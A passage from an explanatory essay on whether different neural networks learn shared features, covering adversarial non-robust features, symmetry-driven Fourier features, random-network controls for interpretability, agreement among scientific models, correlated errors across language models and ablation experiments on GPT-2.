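is also above zero, where δ is any alteration that the attacker may make. A non-robust feature passes the first condition and fails the second. Suppose that y·f(x) averages 0.8 for fur and 0.5 for a faint pattern of pixels, and that the worst alteration lowers the first by 0.2 and the second by 1.5. Fur still averages 0.6 and remains useful. The pattern averages −1.0 and now points to the wrong class.

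To show that networks learn such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They altered each picture invisibly until a standard classifier put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. Every picture of a given class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on this set correctly classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, where guessing would give 10%. The visible features in its training set pointed to the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the invisible ones. When they chose each picture's new class at random, accuracy rose to 63.3%.

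Ilyas and colleagues also trained five architectures on a dataset of this kind made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from the dataset. We would expect this if shared features cause the shared weakness. That explanation doesn't cover every case, since they cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that don't transfer, and a new network trained on those doesn't learn to classify well.

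Non-robust features therefore recur across architectures and predict the labels of new images, so they can't be accidents of one seed or a small training sample. It is harder to say whether they are artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues regard them as genuine regularities, and adversarial vulnerability as a "human phenomenon", since only people consider a tail a more natural cue than a faint pattern.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, reply that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They made images containing only the robust or only the non-robust features of supervised classifiers, and used them to train networks with four objectives: predicting labels, matching two versions of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise (diffusion). They then measured how accurately a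 simple classifier could predict the labels from each network's representation, and expressed this as a share of the accuracy reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four objectives was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On a small version of ImageNet, the share for non-robust features was 0.645 under supervised training but only 0.074 under contrastive learning. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks with different objectives.

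Li and colleagues call these features "paradigm-wise shortcuts". Their results are good evidence that classifiers share them partly because of supervised training, and changing the training objective is clearly the test that exposes this. The results are weaker evidence that the patterns aren't real, because the patterns came from supervised classifiers, and a network that learns to fill in missing patches may gain little from a pattern too faint to affect most pixels. A pattern that predicts labels on unseen photographs must reflect something about how those photographs came about, even if no one can name it. But it isn't a cause of the label, because an attacker can reverse it without changing the object in the photograph.

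Robust features also seem to recur more widely. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that adversarial examples built against classifiers trained for slight robustness fooled ordinary classifiers with other architectures more often than examples built against an ordinary classifier did. The difference was very large when the examples were meant to produce one particular wrong answer. Recurrence is somewhat informative here if researchers measure how widely a feature recurs, not just whether it appears in a second classifier.

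### Features that follow from symmetry

Networks can also share features because their outputs are unaffected by the same changes to the input. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that certain networks must develop wave-like features, called Fourier features, if their output doesn't change under a finite group of symmetries such as rotations.

For example, suppose a unit receives n numbers arranged in a ring, such as the brightness at n points around a circle. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and squares the size of the sum. The weights can be complex numbers, which have both a size and an angle. Rotating the numbers around the ring must not change the unit's response.

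Turning the input one step has the same effect as shifting the weights one step the other way. The response to every input therefore stays the same only if shifting the weights changes nothing except their common angle:

wⱼ₊₁ = c·wⱼ, where c has size 1.

After n steps the weights are back where they started, so cⁿ = 1, and c must be e^(2πik/n) for some whole number k. The weights then form a wave that completes k cycles around the ring. With four points and k = 1, they are 1, i, −1 and −i. The input (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 3 + i, which has a squared size of 10. Rotating the input one step to (0, 3, 1, 0) gives −1 + 3i, which also has a squared size of 10. For a unit with weights 1, 0, 0 and 0, the squared size would be 9 for the first input and 0 for the second.

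Marchetti and colleagues describe their result as purely algebraic, because it depends on what the learner is invariant to and not on the statistics of the data. The result requires that the invariance be exact and that the network belong to a class in which any two sets of weights that compute the same function differ only by something like a change of angle. Single layers of a standard kind meet the second condition, but deep networks meet it only partly.

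Marchetti and colleagues see a common pattern behind several well-known cases of convergence. Early layers of vision models and the visual cortex of mammals both contain Gabor filters, which respond to short stretches of waves. Grid cells, which help animals navigate, fire in periodic patterns, and networks trained to navigate develop similar patterns. The clock-arithmetic networks of Chughtai and colleagues are another example. The theorem fits vision only loosely, because its waves extend across the whole input, while Gabor filters cover a small patch of the image.

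The theorem suggests a way to identify such features. Researchers could keep the invariance requirement but replace the images with unrelated ones or with noise. If a wave-like feature still appears, its form comes from the symmetry. Researchers could also keep the images and train on a task in which position matters.

These features aren't necessarily artefacts, because the symmetry may come from the world. For example, a cow is still a cow wherever it appears in a picture. Marchetti and colleagues show that the complete structure of the symmetry group can be recovered from the weights of a network that is only approximately invariant. Agreement on Fourier features can therefore reveal a symmetry that the networks share, but it isn't evidence that any of the waves corresponds to an object or property in the scene.

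### Random networks as a control

Interpretation tools can find apparently meaningful features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then scored automatic descriptions of a sample of entries by having a language model use each description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

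The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, while the gap was wider for the smallest models. To check that the test could produce a low score, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores fell almost to chance.

A random transformer does pass on information about its input, including which word it has just received. An SAE can recover that information as entries for single words, which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the words that activate an entry:

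H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the entry's total activation that falls on word t. An entry that responds only to "short" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed low. The trained models had therefore learned something that the description scores missed.

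This matters for recurrence because the features that matched best between Pythia and Mamba also tended to respond to a single word. Two networks could share many such features without having learned anything in common. Untrained language models can even have more similar representations overall than trained ones. The obvious control is to search for matching features in untrained copies of both networks and count only the recurrence above the level found there.

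Recurrence may hold up better under this control than description scores do, since almost no entries recurred between the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a random GPT-2. But they trained those SAEs on the same random network, and the control for universality requires two random networks with different weights.

### Agreement far from the training data

Models of molecules and materials are an attractive test case for the proposal because physics describes the structure they should share. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares 59 models. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, some receive the positions of its atoms, others process proteins, and three are general language models.

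On small molecules, string-based and position-based models agreed with each other more than vision and language models had in earlier work with the same measure. Among the materials models, those that predicted energy more accurately had representations closer to the best model's. Edamadaka and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models are approaching a common representation of physical reality.

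The MACE-OFF family of models predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that MACE-OFF's representation works only locally, and note that a more typical model does better on a broader benchmark. The training data may also explain the difference. Most of the materials models were trained on energies calculated with variants of PBE, an approximation to quantum mechanics, whereas MACE-OFF was trained on other molecules and a different approximation. Some of what most of the models share could therefore come from PBE rather than from the physics of matter.

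Edamadaka and colleagues compared the models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On materials like those in their training data, the weaker models disagreed with one another, and models trained on the same dataset resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did. On large, complex molecules unlike anything most of them had trained on, nearly all the models predicted poorly, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The representations had collapsed onto a simple description that lacked important chemical details, and the models now clustered by architecture instead of by dataset.

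High agreement can therefore mean that the models have all learned the relevant structure or that they have all missed it. Accuracy on the same inputs distinguishes these cases, because models that have missed the structure predict badly. On the unfamiliar molecules, the models agreed less about which inputs were closest neighbours and more about the overall arrangement, so a single score could have shown either lower or higher agreement, depending on what it measured.

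### When all the models are wrong

Questions with known answers offer the most direct evidence of shared error. Kim and colleagues found on two leaderboards that when two language models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option far more often than chance would predict. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines the extreme cases, 160 questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from 23% to 100%, where every model gave the same wrong answer.

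A majority vote doesn't remove errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting couldn't identify which one.

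Using one model to check another has the same flaw. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as correct and grading other models against them. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the judge's mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge had got wrong.

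The answer key exposes these errors, so it has to be correct. When 37 models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may occasionally be wrong. A similar problem affects another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. The models' deviations from a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65, even between models from different companies. But every deviation is measured from the same human rating, so any quirk of the rater affects them all and makes the models' mistakes look more alike than they are.

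### Human records and what a feature refers to

These tests all rely on factors that researchers can vary. Critics of convergence object more broadly that nearly all current models learn from records that people made. Photographs show scenes that someone thought worth photographing, in wavelengths that people can see. Text describes the world in categories that people find useful. Satellite images and medical scans widen the record, but people also designed those instruments and decided where to point them. On this view, models are converging on the world as it appears at human scale. Physics gives the objection some support, because theories for different scales use different variables. One description of a gas uses temperature and pressure, while another uses only the positions and speeds of its molecules.

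One reply to the objection is that a variable at human scale can still be a cause. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, whatever other descriptions of the gas exist. So the objection counts much more against the claim that agreement reveals the one true description of reality than against the claim that a shared feature tracks some real variable. The models of matter also agree about structures that nobody has ever seen with the naked eye. This only partly answers the objection, because people chose the datasets and approximations behind these models too, and the agreement lost most of its content outside them. In practice, researchers who want to understand models may be glad to find human concepts inside them, even if the concepts are there only because of the data. But they couldn't count on finding those concepts in a system that learned from something else.

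*The Concept of Representation in ML* avoids much of this dispute by suggesting only that models may be converging on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This leaves open what generates them. The paper is mainly about a different question, which is what a shared feature refers to.

The difficulty goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light. It might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or dimly lit horse". We can't use correlation to tell which, because the state correlates perfectly with "dog or dimly lit horse" either way. It also correlates with the light that the dog reflects and with the pattern this light forms on the camera's sensor. Finding the same state in a hundred models doesn't help, because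 they all respond to the same horses.

A common response in philosophy is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, so an error is a failure to perform that function. In older versions of this theory, functions come from evolution, which would exclude language models. Nicholas Shea argues that functions can also come from learning and feedback, and he emphasizes how the rest of the system uses the state.

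During training, the cow-on-grass feature indicated grass and cows equally well, so its past success doesn't show which one it represents. But the later layers use it to produce the label "cow". If that use determines its function, the feature represents cows, and its response to an empty field is a mistake. Someone who considered only what the feature tracks would call it a grass detector. Shared features need this kind of analysis before anyone can say what they represent, and it requires experiments inside the model.

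### Switching features off

The usual experiment is ablation, removing a feature's contribution and seeing how the output changes. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, applied it to GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with the name that has appeared only once.

An SAE learned features that each responded strongly when one particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, the units in which the model scores possible next words. The model preferred the right name by 3.73 logits on average, or odds of about 42 to 1. Losing 0.7 logits would reduce those odds to about 21 to 1, so the model does use the feature but would still give the right answer without it.

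GPT-2 still preferred the right name in 98% of the sentences with fifteen name features ablated at once. Those fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the full dictionary, so the rest of the dictionary could easily carry the same information. A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a model does not use a feature, because other features can compensate.

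Munigety also found that the more exclusively a feature responded to its name, and so the more convincing it looked, the smaller its effect on the output tended to be (a correlation of −0.56). When the sentences contained unfamiliar words, new names or different wording, features could still respond as before while their effect on the output shrank considerably, which a researcher who checked only the responses would have missed.

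Even a large ablation effect wouldn't show that a feature tracks a variable in the world. Ablating a non-robust feature could change a classifier's answers, but researchers still wouldn't know what the invisible pattern corresponds to, or whether it corresponds to anything outside the dataset. Ablation affects only what happens after the feature, so a test of tracking has to change the input. For GPT-2's name features, researchers can swap the names in the sentence. For a model of molecules, they can move one atom and recalculate the energy. For the pasture classifier, they need new photographs, such as one of a cow on sand.
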